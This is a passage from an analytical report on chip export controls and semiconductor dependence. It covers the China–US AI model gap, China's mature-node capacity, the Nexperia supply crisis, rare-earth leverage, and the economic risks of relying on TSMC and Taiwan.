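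China's lag of six to nine months is shorter than the difference in computing power would predict. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. If training becomes four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed, a laboratory with a seventh of its rival's computing power should be about 17 months behind. One would expect a lag of six to nine months from a laboratory with between a third and a half of its rival's computing power.

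An opponent of the controls could conclude that computing power matters less than supporters think, but there are several other explanations with different implications.

National totals of AI chips may be a poor guide to how many the leading laboratories use. Frontier laboratories neither own nor use most of the world's AI chips, and American companies need many of their chips to serve customers. A Chinese laboratory that concentrates its chips on training, and rents more abroad, could be much closer to its American rivals than the national ratio suggests. Better methods also spread quickly through published papers and downloadable models, so China can benefit from research that took far more computing power than it has.

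Distillation may account for part of the difference. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the gap depends mostly on how easily Chinese companies can copy American models. It could stay small under strict chip controls, and could widen without any change to them if American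 companies got better at stopping the copying.

The gap also reflects earlier, looser controls. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and Huawei is only now running out of stockpiled memory. A Chinese model released in 2026 may have trained mostly on chips that its developer bought before the tightest controls. The full effect of those controls on Chinese models might not appear until 2027 or 2028.

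The size of the gap between Chinese and American models does not show how well the export controls have worked. Chinese models would probably trail somewhat even with free trade in chips, because American laboratories started earlier and have more money, so the controls probably do not account for the whole gap. Its small size does not prove that they failed, either.

### What the controls have cost American companies

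In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani and colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. Together, these suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced those customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

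The $130 billion is what investors thought the lost business was worth at the time, not cash the companies lost. The study also describes conditions before the recent rise in demand for AI chips. Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, about 12% of that quarter's revenue from data-centre processors, according to figures in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia has since more than made up for the loss elsewhere. A smaller supplier with a few large Chinese customers doesn't have the AI boom to rely on, so the controls may still be expensive for it.

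### Measurements that would settle the question

Both camps have made predictions that the next two years can test, now that Huawei's stock of foreign memory is nearly gone:

| Measurement | Result that would suggest the controls work | Result that would suggest they don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei's output in 2027 | It stalls once the foreign memory runs out | It keeps rising quickly on Chinese memory |
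| Working dies per SMIC wafer at 7 nm and below | Few, with slow improvement | A number close to TSMC's for dies of similar size |
| Location checks on chips sold abroad | Nearly all are where the buyers said | Large numbers are missing |
| Cloud companies' sales to Chinese customers | They fall after November 2026 and domestic chips don't fill the gap | They barely change, or Chinese companies manage without them |
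| Computing power behind each country's best models | Chinese models fall further behind as the difference grows | The gap stays at six to nine months despite a growing difference |

The last row matters most and is the hardest to measure, because laboratories on both sides keep their training figures secret. Researchers would also need to separate out models trained on the outputs of American models. The rental figures would be the easiest to get. BIS could require cloud companies to report how much computing power they sell to customers headquartered in China, and one year of those reports would narrow the range more than another estimate of smuggling.

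## Whether China's older chips give it leverage

Factories in China have about a third of the world's capacity for older chips. But BIS estimated in December 2024 that Chinese-owned foundries had made only 2.8% of the chips in the products of the American companies it surveyed. Neither figure gave reason to expect the shortage of October 2025, when Beijing stopped exports from one company's Chinese plants and carmakers began to run out of parts that cost less than a cent.

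A supplier has leverage if it can withhold a part for longer than its customers can manage without it, and is willing to accept the harm to itself. Its leverage depends on its market share, but also on its customers' stocks, the time they need to approve another part, and the spare capacity of other suppliers.

### Capacity shares and who counts them

TrendForce's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023) forecast that China's share of older-chip capacity would rise from 29% in 2023 to 33% in 2027, while Taiwan's fell from 49% to 42%. The Congressional Research Service cites a later TrendForce figure of 34% for China in 2024. If both figures measure the same thing, China passed its forecast 2027 share three years early. Using IDC data, the Congressional Research Service expects China's share to exceed 38% by 2030, "if not sooner".

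USTR projects a much higher share, about half of the world's capacity by 2029, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR initiates Section 301 investigation on China's targeting of the semiconductor industry* (2024). But that projection covers only "foundational logic", which excludes power devices, sensors and most analog chips. Liang's *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027* gives a figure close to TrendForce's, but for foundry capacity at 28 nm alone.

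TrendForce probably counts only foundries, since Taiwan could hardly have 49% of a total that included Texas Instruments, Infineon and other companies that make their own older chips. Forecasts also depend on announced plans, and companies don't build everything they announce. For example, BIS cites a projection that Chinese capacity for chips between 20 and 40 nm would more than triple, which is based on factories that companies had announced by December 2023.

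Counts of Chinese chip output also depend on whether they go by the factory's location or its owner, because TSMC, Samsung and Texas Instruments all have fabs in China. Counting by owner is better for judging the threat of subsidised competition, because foreign firms have no reason to sell at a loss to serve Beijing's plans. But Beijing can stop exports from any factory on its territory, so counting by location is better for judging the risk of an embargo.

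### Who buys the output

Ma reports that SMIC earned 90.8% of its revenue from China and 7.8% from the United States in the third quarter of 2026. American customers paid it about $250 million that quarter, or roughly $1 billion a year. If every Chinese producer sold 9.2% of its output abroad, as SMIC does, Chinese exports would make up about 3% of the world's older chips (0.34 × 0.092 ≈ 0.03). This estimate is rough because SMIC also makes some advanced chips and other Chinese producers may export more.

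By contrast, China's customs figures put exports of integrated circuits at $341 billion in the first ten months of 2026, more than double the year before. But that total includes chips from foreign-owned plants, including Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory factories, and chips that companies send to China only for packaging. SMIC's figure, on the other hand, undercounts exports because it excludes chips that leave China inside finished goods.

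SMIC's results also show how foreign buyers can lose supply without an order from Beijing. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the company had shifted capacity towards Chinese customers because their demand was growing faster. Sales to China rose 7% from the previous quarter, and sales to everyone else were roughly flat.

Ebrahimi (2024), writing for the French think tank Ifri, expected Chinese demand to roughly keep pace with Chinese capacity and considered a direct flood of cheap chips into Western markets unlikely. Ebrahimi worried more that foreign chips once sold to China would pile up elsewhere. SMIC's sales fit the prediction about Chinese demand. The concern about foreign chips has not been properly tested, because AI demand in 2026 has absorbed most of the chips that lost their Chinese buyers.

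### What American companies found in their own products

Of the 97 companies in the BIS survey, 44% could not say whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries, 38% knew that some did, and 17% could confirm that none did. BIS estimated from the available answers that two thirds of the companies' products, by revenue, contained or probably contained at least one such chip. When it included chips from foreign-owned fabs in China, the share rose to 84%.

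Each product contained a small number of Chinese chips. By value, they made up 1.3% of the chips the companies used, or about $1.4 billion out of $111 billion. If 2.8% of its chips were Chinese, an average car with 1,700 chips would have about 48 Chinese ones. Almost all the Chinese chips came through American or European chip designers. Three large companies of the 97 surveyed accounted for 80% of the Chinese chips, so the estimate is less reliable than the sample size suggests.

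BIS separately asked 22 chip suppliers about the foundries they hire. Chinese-owned foundries made less than 2% of the chips the suppliers sold. The suppliers also used another foundry for 41% of those chips, but said no other was available for 31%. If those chips sell for average prices, less than 0.6% of the suppliers' sales depended on a Chinese foundry with no substitute. Some suppliers said they had looked for a substitute but found no foundry outside China willing to take their business. One told BIS that "No other region is growing mature node capacity like China".

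These answers describe a shallow dependence that could deepen. They also leave out an important kind of dependence, on Chinese packaging and testing, because BIS classified chips by where a fab processed the wafer. If a fab in Germany processed the wafer, the chip counted as German even if it was packaged and tested in China.

### The glut and the boom

From 2023 to 2025, most warnings about older chips were based on an expected glut. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025), a report to Congress, treated overcapacity as a serious threat, and suppliers in the BIS survey also warned of it. The fear was reasonable, since many older fabs were half empty in 2023.

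By 2026 the fabs were nearly full. Average utilisation of the ten largest foundries' 8-inch lines was nearly 90%, up from about 80% in 2025, according to TrendForce figures carried by I-Connect007. SMIC reached 97.3% in the third quarter, partly because urgent orders led it to postpone some of its own engineering runs. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, ran at 102.8% in the second quarter. Utilisation can exceed 100% because rated capacity is a planning figure rather than a physical limit.

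Hua Hong then raised its prices by about 10–15% on average in 2026 and expects a further increase in 2027, according to 张甜甜 (2026) in *四季度量价齐升有望延续，华虹宏力、中芯国际股价齐涨*. Its chairman, Bai Peng, said AI was helping to drive more than half of its end products. SMIC expects revenue to grow by 4–6% in the fourth quarter, with about half of that growth coming from higher prices. Nexchip, another Chinese foundry, raised prices by 10% in June, and Taiwan's PSMC raised them by 10–15% for logic and 45% for memory, as 丰宁 reports. Chip companies such as Infineon and STMicroelectronics then charged their own customers more.

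This refutes the forecast of a glut by 2026. It also weakens the claim that Chinese foundries always sell below cost to win customers, since SMIC and Hua Hong raised prices when they could and reported gross margins of 29.9% and 24.6%. However, gross margins exclude research and financing costs, and subsidies can inflate them by lowering the cost of machines and buildings.

The boom has not removed the risk of dependence and may be adding to it. TSMC and Samsung have been cutting 8-inch capacity since 2025, while other foundries have switched lines from display drivers and image sensors to power chips for AI servers. TrendForce finds that customers displaced from those lines have moved orders to mainland Chinese fabs, seeking stable prices and supply. Western and Taiwanese producers can therefore leave parts of the market without a price war, because other chips are more profitable to make.

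An embargo is also harder to absorb when other producers' fabs are nearly full. Suppose China withheld 15% of the supply of some type of chip. The remaining producers would have to raise output by 17.6% to replace it (15 ÷ 85). Fabs running at 80% of capacity could in principle produce 25% more, but fabs at 90% could add only 11%.

The glut may only be delayed. 芯师爷 (2026), a Chinese trade publication, reports in *芯片涨价函满天飞，晶圆厂先成大赢家？* that Nexchip and other Chinese companies have been expanding 12-inch production since 2024, and warns that another price war will follow if demand doesn't keep up. Even a modest mismatch would be enough. If capacity grew by 8% a year and demand by 5%, utilisation would fall from 95% to 85% in four years, and fabs would start cutting prices to fill their lines.

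Zhao expects a severe shortage of capacity in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. He benefits if customers believe this, because they will sign contracts sooner. If he is right, the Section 301 tariff increase due in June 2027 would take effect during a shortage, and the effect of the new Chinese fabs on their competitors would not be clear before 2029.

### How Nexperia lost its supply chain

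Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, grew out of the chip division of Philips. It makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips, which switch currents and protect circuits in almost every electronic module of a car. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Before the dispute, Nexperia made wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and sent most of them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging and testing. About 70% of its products passed through that plant.

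The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and the affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. This gave him power to block company decisions but did not transfer ownership. According to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had been improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. In a separate case brought by members of Nexperia's board, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee.

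The Dutch government denies that it acted under American pressure. But *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) reports that, according to court documents, Dutch officials told Nexperia it might get an exemption from the US restrictions if it removed Zhang. Both accounts could be true, since the government could have had real concerns about Zhang and a new reason to act on them quickly.

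On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts without a licence. The Dutch government could supervise Nexperia's headquarters but could not make the Dongguan plant ship parts. Nissan and Honda cut production, the German supplier Bosch reduced working hours, and Volvo and Volkswagen warned of possible factory closures. A Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post found that Bosch and three other large suppliers were days from halting some production when exports resumed.

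After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of October, China announced on 1 November that it would ease the block. The Dutch suspended their order on 19 November, calling China's measures "a show of goodwill". Even so, Tan reports that European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026.

One reason is that Nexperia had split. The Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese side no longer took instructions from Nijmegen. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation and found that the split had severely disrupted production and put deliveries at risk (Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*). Wingtech said it regretted that the court had not restored its rights as a shareholder, while Nexperia's lawyer accused Wingtech of putting other interests above Nexperia's (ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation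 into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026)).

Each half of Nexperia has since tried to replace what the other supplied. Nexperia China says it reached mass production on Chinese 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after losing its wafer supply (Zhang (2026), in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). Its head expects the three main product lines to have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Nexperia China also cut some prices in August, while its competitors were raising theirs. The Dutch side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring outside manufacturers.

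Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in a Dongguan court, which has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain (Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million, and allowed the court-appointed officials to look for new investors (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no force in China.

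Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said that week that the two halves could still reunite, and that the Dutch business was gaining from customers who wanted supplies independent of China (TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026)). Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026, and a profit of 1.5 billion yuan became a loss of 623 million, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Some of the fall in revenue presumably reflects a change in accounting, since a parent stops counting the sales of a subsidiary it no longer controls.

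### Why such cheap parts stopped production

Nexperia had only about 5% of the world market for simple silicon components used in cars, according to Hazarika (2025) of the research firm S&P Global Mobility, but its share by number of parts was much higher. The firm reviewed teardowns of about 100 recent vehicles and found dozens to hundreds of Nexperia chips in every one.

Hazarika considered the parts fairly easy to replace. They follow common industry standards, and Infineon, Onsemi, Renesas and others sell equivalents. Tan takes nearly the opposite view: "if you want to build a Volvo, you need a Nexperia chip". Reuters reporting explains most of the difference. An engineer can find an equivalent quickly, but parts that look identical can behave differently in a vehicle, so the supplier has to test the new part in each module and get approval. One person in the industry said this could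 take the German supplier Hella up to a year. Hella said it was switching to already approved alternatives where it could.

A carmaker with six weeks of stock and a six-month approval process for replacement parts will stop production if its supply is cut off, even if equivalent parts are available nearby. The price of the part hardly matters, except that a low price makes buyers careless. One European carmaker didn't normally arrange alternatives to Nexperia's chips because they were so cheap and easy to get.

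Low prices also make the problem cheap to fix. If a car contains 300 of these parts at half a cent each, they cost $1.50 per car. A company that builds 1 million cars a year could hold six months' supply for about $750,000, the price of 25 cars at $30,000 each. The real cost would be higher, because the company can't know which part will run short and must hold many types, often at its suppliers' factories. Toyota already tells its suppliers to keep several months of chips, a policy it adopted after the 2011 earthquake in Japan.

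The Nexperia dispute is good evidence that China can cause serious damage with older chips for a few weeks. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would do so unprovoked, because the Dutch government had just taken powers over the Chinese-owned company. China's export block also relied on packaging, which is easier to move than wafer production, and it led both Nexperia and its customers to start building supplies elsewhere.

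### The shortage of 2021

Carmakers had been through a worse, unplanned disruption four years earlier. They cancelled chip orders when the pandemic began, and foundries gave the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. When car sales recovered, carmakers had to wait behind those customers. A fire at a Japanese chip factory in 2021 worsened the shortage, and carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than planned. The shortage helped persuade Congress to pass the CHIPS Act, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US to gather intelligence on Chinese chipmakers as Biden mulls tariffs*.

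Hazarika notes that that shortage affected microcontrollers, analog chips and foundry capacity at many suppliers at once. The Nexperia block affected one supplier of standard parts. Losing a few older chips can therefore close car factories even when no hostile government is involved, so larger stocks would be worth having even if China never imposed another embargo.

Beijing could loosen the Nexperia block within a month and choose whom to supply. Some buyers got chips during the dispute by purchasing through Chinese entities and paying in yuan. In 2021, by contrast, no government could have ended the shortage in return for a concession.

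### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has used minerals more often than chips to apply pressure, and with more success. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year, and it has now extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, though exports to American military users remain forbidden (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

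Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it added five more and claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips made using American technology. It paused the October rules under the truce and has extended the pause to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The pause never covered the April licensing rules, which still apply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

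Global Rift puts China's share of rare-earth refining at more than 90%, compared with about a third for older chips. A magnet maker that loses its Chinese supplier has almost no other source, while a carmaker short of diodes can buy from Infineon once it has approved the part. Beijing can also keep the licensing requirement in place indefinitely and grant licences one at a time, which lets it adjust the pressure without announcing a new ban.

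According to Tan, the United States reduced tariffs and delayed the affiliates rule for a year in the October 2025 truce. China paused its rare-earth controls, promised to act on chemicals used to make fentanyl, and agreed to let Nexperia's exports resume. Because these terms were negotiated together, outsiders can't tell how much the chips contributed. The rare earths probably mattered more to Washington, since China's controls on them directly threatened American industry and weapons production, while most of the alarm about Nexperia came from Europe.

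### What would show that the leverage is real

The clearest proof that older chips give China leverage would be a concession that Beijing won by blocking exports of those chips alone, while it kept exporting minerals. The block would have to last longer than customers' stocks and the time they need to approve replacement chips, which for many car parts means most of a year. A shorter block could still be expensive, but a government that expected it to end soon would have less reason to concede.

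Dependence could also be detected before any embargo. BIS could repeat its survey and ask where companies package and test their chips as well as where they make the wafers. If the share of chips with no source outside China rose well above the 2024 level, the danger would be growing even if China's share of world capacity stayed the same. A rise in SMIC's foreign sales from 9% of revenue would also suggest growing dependence, particularly if customers stayed after the present shortage ended.

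The next downturn will better test the fear that cheap Chinese chips will drive other producers out of the market. The warnings of 2023 to 2025 will have been early but correct if Chinese foundries keep expanding at a loss while American, European and Taiwanese producers permanently close production lines. If Chinese companies instead cut investment as their rivals do, the threat is smaller than those warnings implied.

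Carmakers can reduce China's leverage themselves. Nexperia's customers have had more than a year to approve second sources, and the Dutch half of the company is building packaging lines outside China. If another stoppage at Dongguan closed car factories in 2027, it would mean that companies had not protected themselves against a known threat, even though they could have done so fairly cheaply.

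## What reliance on TSMC puts at risk

A company that loses access to TSMC's newest processes has almost no alternative. Samsung and Intel make chips of the same class, but they could take on only a small part of TSMC's orders. By contrast, a carmaker that loses Nexperia's diodes can buy similar ones from Infineon once it has approved them.

### How much comes from TSMC, and how much from Taiwan

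TSMC's revenue was about $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce put that at 72.5% of the foundry market, with Samsung at 5.9% and SMIC at 5.4% (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*). Counterpoint put TSMC's share at 73% for the same quarter. Both figures are shares of revenue, and they overstate TSMC's share of wafers produced because a 3 nm wafer sells for many times the price of a 28 nm one. They also exclude the chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves.

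For leading-edge chips, TSMC's share of foundry revenue is higher. Processes at 7 nm and below brought in 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. If the share was similar a quarter earlier, TSMC earned roughly $32 billion from them. Samsung's and SMIC's foundry businesses earned about $6.3 billion between them from chips of every kind. Even if all of that had been leading-edge work, TSMC would have had:

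32 ÷ (32 + 6.3) ≈ 84%

Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips in 2024 and 31% for less advanced ones, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026), the news company's research arm. The 62% would be higher without the fabs where Intel and Samsung make their own processors. It understates the risk to AI, since nearly all the leading accelerators come from TSMC. The 3 nm and 2 nm processes accounted for 41% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter. In February, Bloomberg Economics described Taiwan as the only source of the advanced nodes that the iPhone needs. TSMC's Arizona fabs have been making chips a generation or more behind those nodes.

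Advanced packaging, which even processors made in Arizona may need, is also concentrated in Taiwan. TSMC does most of this work at Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung, Tainan and Chiayi.

### Why customers can't switch quickly

Moving a chip design from TSMC to Samsung's 3 nm process commonly takes one to two years. Designers work from a foundry's process design kit, a set of files describing how its transistors and wires behave and how closely they can be placed. They build the chip from blocks already proven on the same process, such as memory interfaces. Samsung's process has different transistors and spacing rules from TSMC's, so a designer who moves has to license or redesign many of the blocks, lay out the chip again, check its timing and pay for new masks (the plates that carry the chip's pattern). The first wafers then spend about three months in the fab, and testing often turns up faults that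 require another round.

Companies have moved chips between foundries faster by preparing in advance. In December 2021 Qualcomm launched a phone processor made by Samsung, and less than six months later it announced a TSMC version of nearly the same design. It must have begun the second version well before the first went on sale. In 2015 Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make its A9 processor, which meant paying for two layouts of one chip. Few companies pay for a second layout now, because a layout costs far more at 3 nm than it did in 2015.

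A finished second design would not help much without somewhere to make it. Samsung's foundry revenue is about a tenth of what TSMC earns from leading-edge chips alone. Samsung raised prices for new 4 nm orders by up to 15% in July and could not fill all the orders it received, 丰宁 reports. Intel is the more interesting alternative because its 18A process reportedly yields 85% working chips, and AMD, Nvidia, Apple and others have placed designs on 18A or its successor, 14A. But those orders are for future production, and Intel would have to build many more production lines before it could replace much of TSMC's output.

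Depending on one supplier ordinarily means paying high prices, and TSMC's customers already do, without any crisis in the Taiwan Strait. TSMC plans to charge 5–10% more for processes at 7 nm and below in 2027, plus a premium of 10–15% on extra orders for high-performance chips, so some customers would pay about 25% more. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites supply chain sources who heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly than before. TSMC's operating margin was 58.7% in the third quarter.

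### Ways the supply could fail

| Event | What stops first | Likely time to recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong earthquake | Machines in the nearest fabs, and the wafers inside them | Days to weeks |
| Long power cut | Every fab on the affected part of the grid | About three months |
| Blockade by sea only | Gas deliveries, then chemicals and spare parts | Months, if the fabs shut down |
| Blockade by sea and air | Chip exports, at once | Months after the blockade ends |
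| War | Exports, imports, power and staffing together | Years, if it destroys fabs |

The recovery times are approximate, and only the first has been tested often. TSMC put its losses at about NT$3 billion from the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, and at NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million) from a smaller but closer one in January 2025. It had most of its machines running again within days. A much worse earthquake is possible. If it ruined 50 EUV machines, replacing them would take about a year even if every other customer waited, because ASML sells only about 50 a year.

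Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned in July 2026 that a fab that stops needs at least 90 days to return to normal, and that a complete loss of Taiwan's energy supply would hurt the world economy more than the Great Depression did. Taiwan's economics ministry replied that the island's fabs had recovered quickly from several major earthquakes (SUN Media, 2026) and that Taiwan had never suffered a complete break in chip supply (Central News Agency, 2026). Gelsinger stands to gain from worry about Taiwan, because he chairs xLight, an American lithography start-up that Washington has agreed to fund. But the ministry's evidence doesn't refute his warning. After an earthquake, the power comes back and foreign engineers can fly in with parts, and a blockade would prevent both.

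Fuel is the weakest point. Taiwan imports almost all its energy, and Vigil Consilium's *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026) lists the required reserves as 11 days of gas, about 30 days of coal and 90 days of oil. The gas requirement rises to 14 days in 2027. Gas generates more of Taiwan's electricity than any other fuel, and the island has had no nuclear power since May 2025.

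Taiwan would still have some electricity on the twelfth day. If the government halved gas use at the start, 11 days of gas would last 22. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so officials could in principle keep its fabs running for longer by cutting off other users. But they would have to keep supplying power to the companies that provide the fabs' gases and chemicals, and justify to households why chip exports came first.

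Nuclear reactors would help, since one load of fuel lasts about 18 months. On 28 November 2026, Taiwanese voters chose to end the "nuclear-free homeland" policy, but the vote doesn't require any plant to restart (Wu 2026, *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*). The most recently closed plant could restart in about two years if the cabinet is satisfied on safety, waste and public agreement.

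The Iran war partly tested Taiwan's energy supply in 2026, when the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off its gas from Qatar. In June, the state energy company expected Qatari cargoes to resume in early September at the earliest (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). Domestic supply was still stable in late July (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*).

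The outlook for helium, which fabs use for cooling and for detecting leaks, looked worse. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025 (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July 2026, the United States had become its main source of helium (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). So Taiwan can lose its largest supplier of a critical material and find another within months, as long as ships can reach its ports.

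During a sea-only blockade, Taiwan could at first keep exporting chips, which are light and valuable enough to travel by air, while its fuel ran down. If China closed the air routes too, Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks abroad to run out within weeks. In a war, missiles aimed at military targets could hit nearby fabs, and cyberattacks or cut cables could disable them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader would find the fabs inoperable because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

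### What the loss estimates assume

| Estimate | Event | Fall in world output in the first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bloomberg Economics, January 2024 | War | 10.2%, about $10 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | War | 9.6%, $10.6 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | Sea and air blockade | 5.3%, about $5.9 trillion |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | War | $10 trillion |
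| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | 2.8%, $2.7 trillion |

The war figures include more than the cost of losing TSMC. In its 2026 war scenario, Bloomberg Economics also assumes that trade between the United States and China stops completely, US allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods, ports across East Asia lose capacity, and markets panic about as badly as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine. In the scenario, China also halts its chip exports, which removes another 32% of the world's capacity for older chips.

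The blockade scenario comes closer to isolating Taiwan's fabs. It has the world losing Taiwanese chips, the United States and China imposing 50% tariffs on each other, and a milder shock in financial markets. Bloomberg Economics attributes most of the damage to the missing chips. Industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion of value a year, and it assumes that their output falls by 60% for advanced electronics and by 30% for cars, appliances and the rest:

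$5.9 trillion × 30% ≈ $1.8 trillion
$5.9 trillion × 60% ≈ $3.5 trillion

The direct loss from missing Taiwanese chips therefore lies between those figures. Losses in other industries are additional, such as when a steel mill sells less because car factories close. For the war scenario, the same calculation with the largest assumed drop, 75%, gives at most $4.4 trillion out of $10.6 trillion. South Korea's loss of 23% of GDP appears to consist of 15.5 percentage points from chips, 6 from trade and 1.5 from finance, based on figures in Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. Chips would then account for two thirds of the loss, but South Korea builds more electronics than most countries and probably depends on chips more than the world as a whole does.

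All of this assumes that a factory with 30% fewer chips makes 30% fewer products. Companies might do better than that by saving scarce chips for their most valuable products, or worse, because one missing chip can delay production of a whole car. When Bloomberg Economics modeled the extreme case, in which every chip-using industry stops, the estimated loss from a war rose above 15% of world output. Its 2024 estimate for the same case was 14%.

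It also assumes that a blockade lasts a year, purely to make the scenarios comparable, and says that a real one would probably end much sooner. The Institute for Economics and Peace, on its site Vision of Humanity, puts the cost of a blockade at less than half as much. The two estimates differ even more for Taiwan, whose economy shrinks by 12.5% in one and nearly 40% in the other. The cost of a blockade is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of two or so.

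A war would hurt some industries more than others. Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales, while PC sales would fall less, by 30–40%, because Intel makes many of its own processors. Taiwan supplies about 18% of the chips that carmakers need. Some losses would be unrelated to Taiwan's fabs. A later Bloomberg study, summarised in CNA's *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球 歐盟首年經損2兆美元* (2026), estimates that a war would cost the European Union about $2 trillion in the first year. It names Germany as the worst-hit member, partly because German manufacturers need Chinese rare earths.

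Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) compares these estimates with the Hormuz closure and predicts that a Taiwan crisis would be worse because buyers can't easily store or replace chips. That is right about accelerators, but carmakers can stockpile older chips.

### Whether chips protect Taiwan

In 2000 the journalist Craig Addison argued that Taiwan's chip industry acts as a "silicon shield". In his view, China holds back from attacking because an attack would cut off chips its own economy needs, and the United States has a reason to defend the island because it depends on those chips too.

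The loss estimates give this some support. China's GDP falls by 11% in the Bloomberg war scenario, against 6.6% for the United States. TSMC makes most of the processors that Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo buy from Qualcomm and MediaTek, and Chinese factories assemble much of the world's electronics around Taiwanese chips. But much of the economic deterrent would exist even if Taiwan made no chips, because China would also lose trade that passes through the Taiwan Strait. That trade is worth about $1.3 trillion and includes 58% of China's seaborne imports, according to research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026).

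In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that the usual account of how TSMC deters an invasion gets the mechanism wrong. They think conquest would be pointless because the fabs stop without ASML's machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. If TSMC could make leading-edge chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have more reason to invade, because it could capture the fabs and run them, as Japan captured oil fields in the Second World War. This explains why China could not profit from seizing TSMC, but it does less to explain why China would hold back if it wanted Taiwan for other reasons and was prepared to lose the fabs.

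Those other reasons matter more to Beijing. Every Chinese leader since Mao has treated unification as a central goal, and Bloomberg Economics considers a Taiwanese move towards formal independence the most likely trigger for an invasion. A government that believed it was about to lose Taiwan for good might accept a very deep recession.

Export controls may weaken TSMC's value as a deterrent to war. Pham and Scholten discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade discourages war only while leaders expect it to continue. Each new American restriction gives Chinese leaders less reason to expect that TSMC's chips will stay available, and the latest one made TSMC halt some orders for Chinese designers. If China already can't buy the best chips, it has less to lose from a war that cuts off the supply. Taiwan's Liberty Times (2026) relays a related argument that China could make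 the deterrent useless without beating TSMC, as long as Chinese fabs became good enough to meet the country's essential needs.

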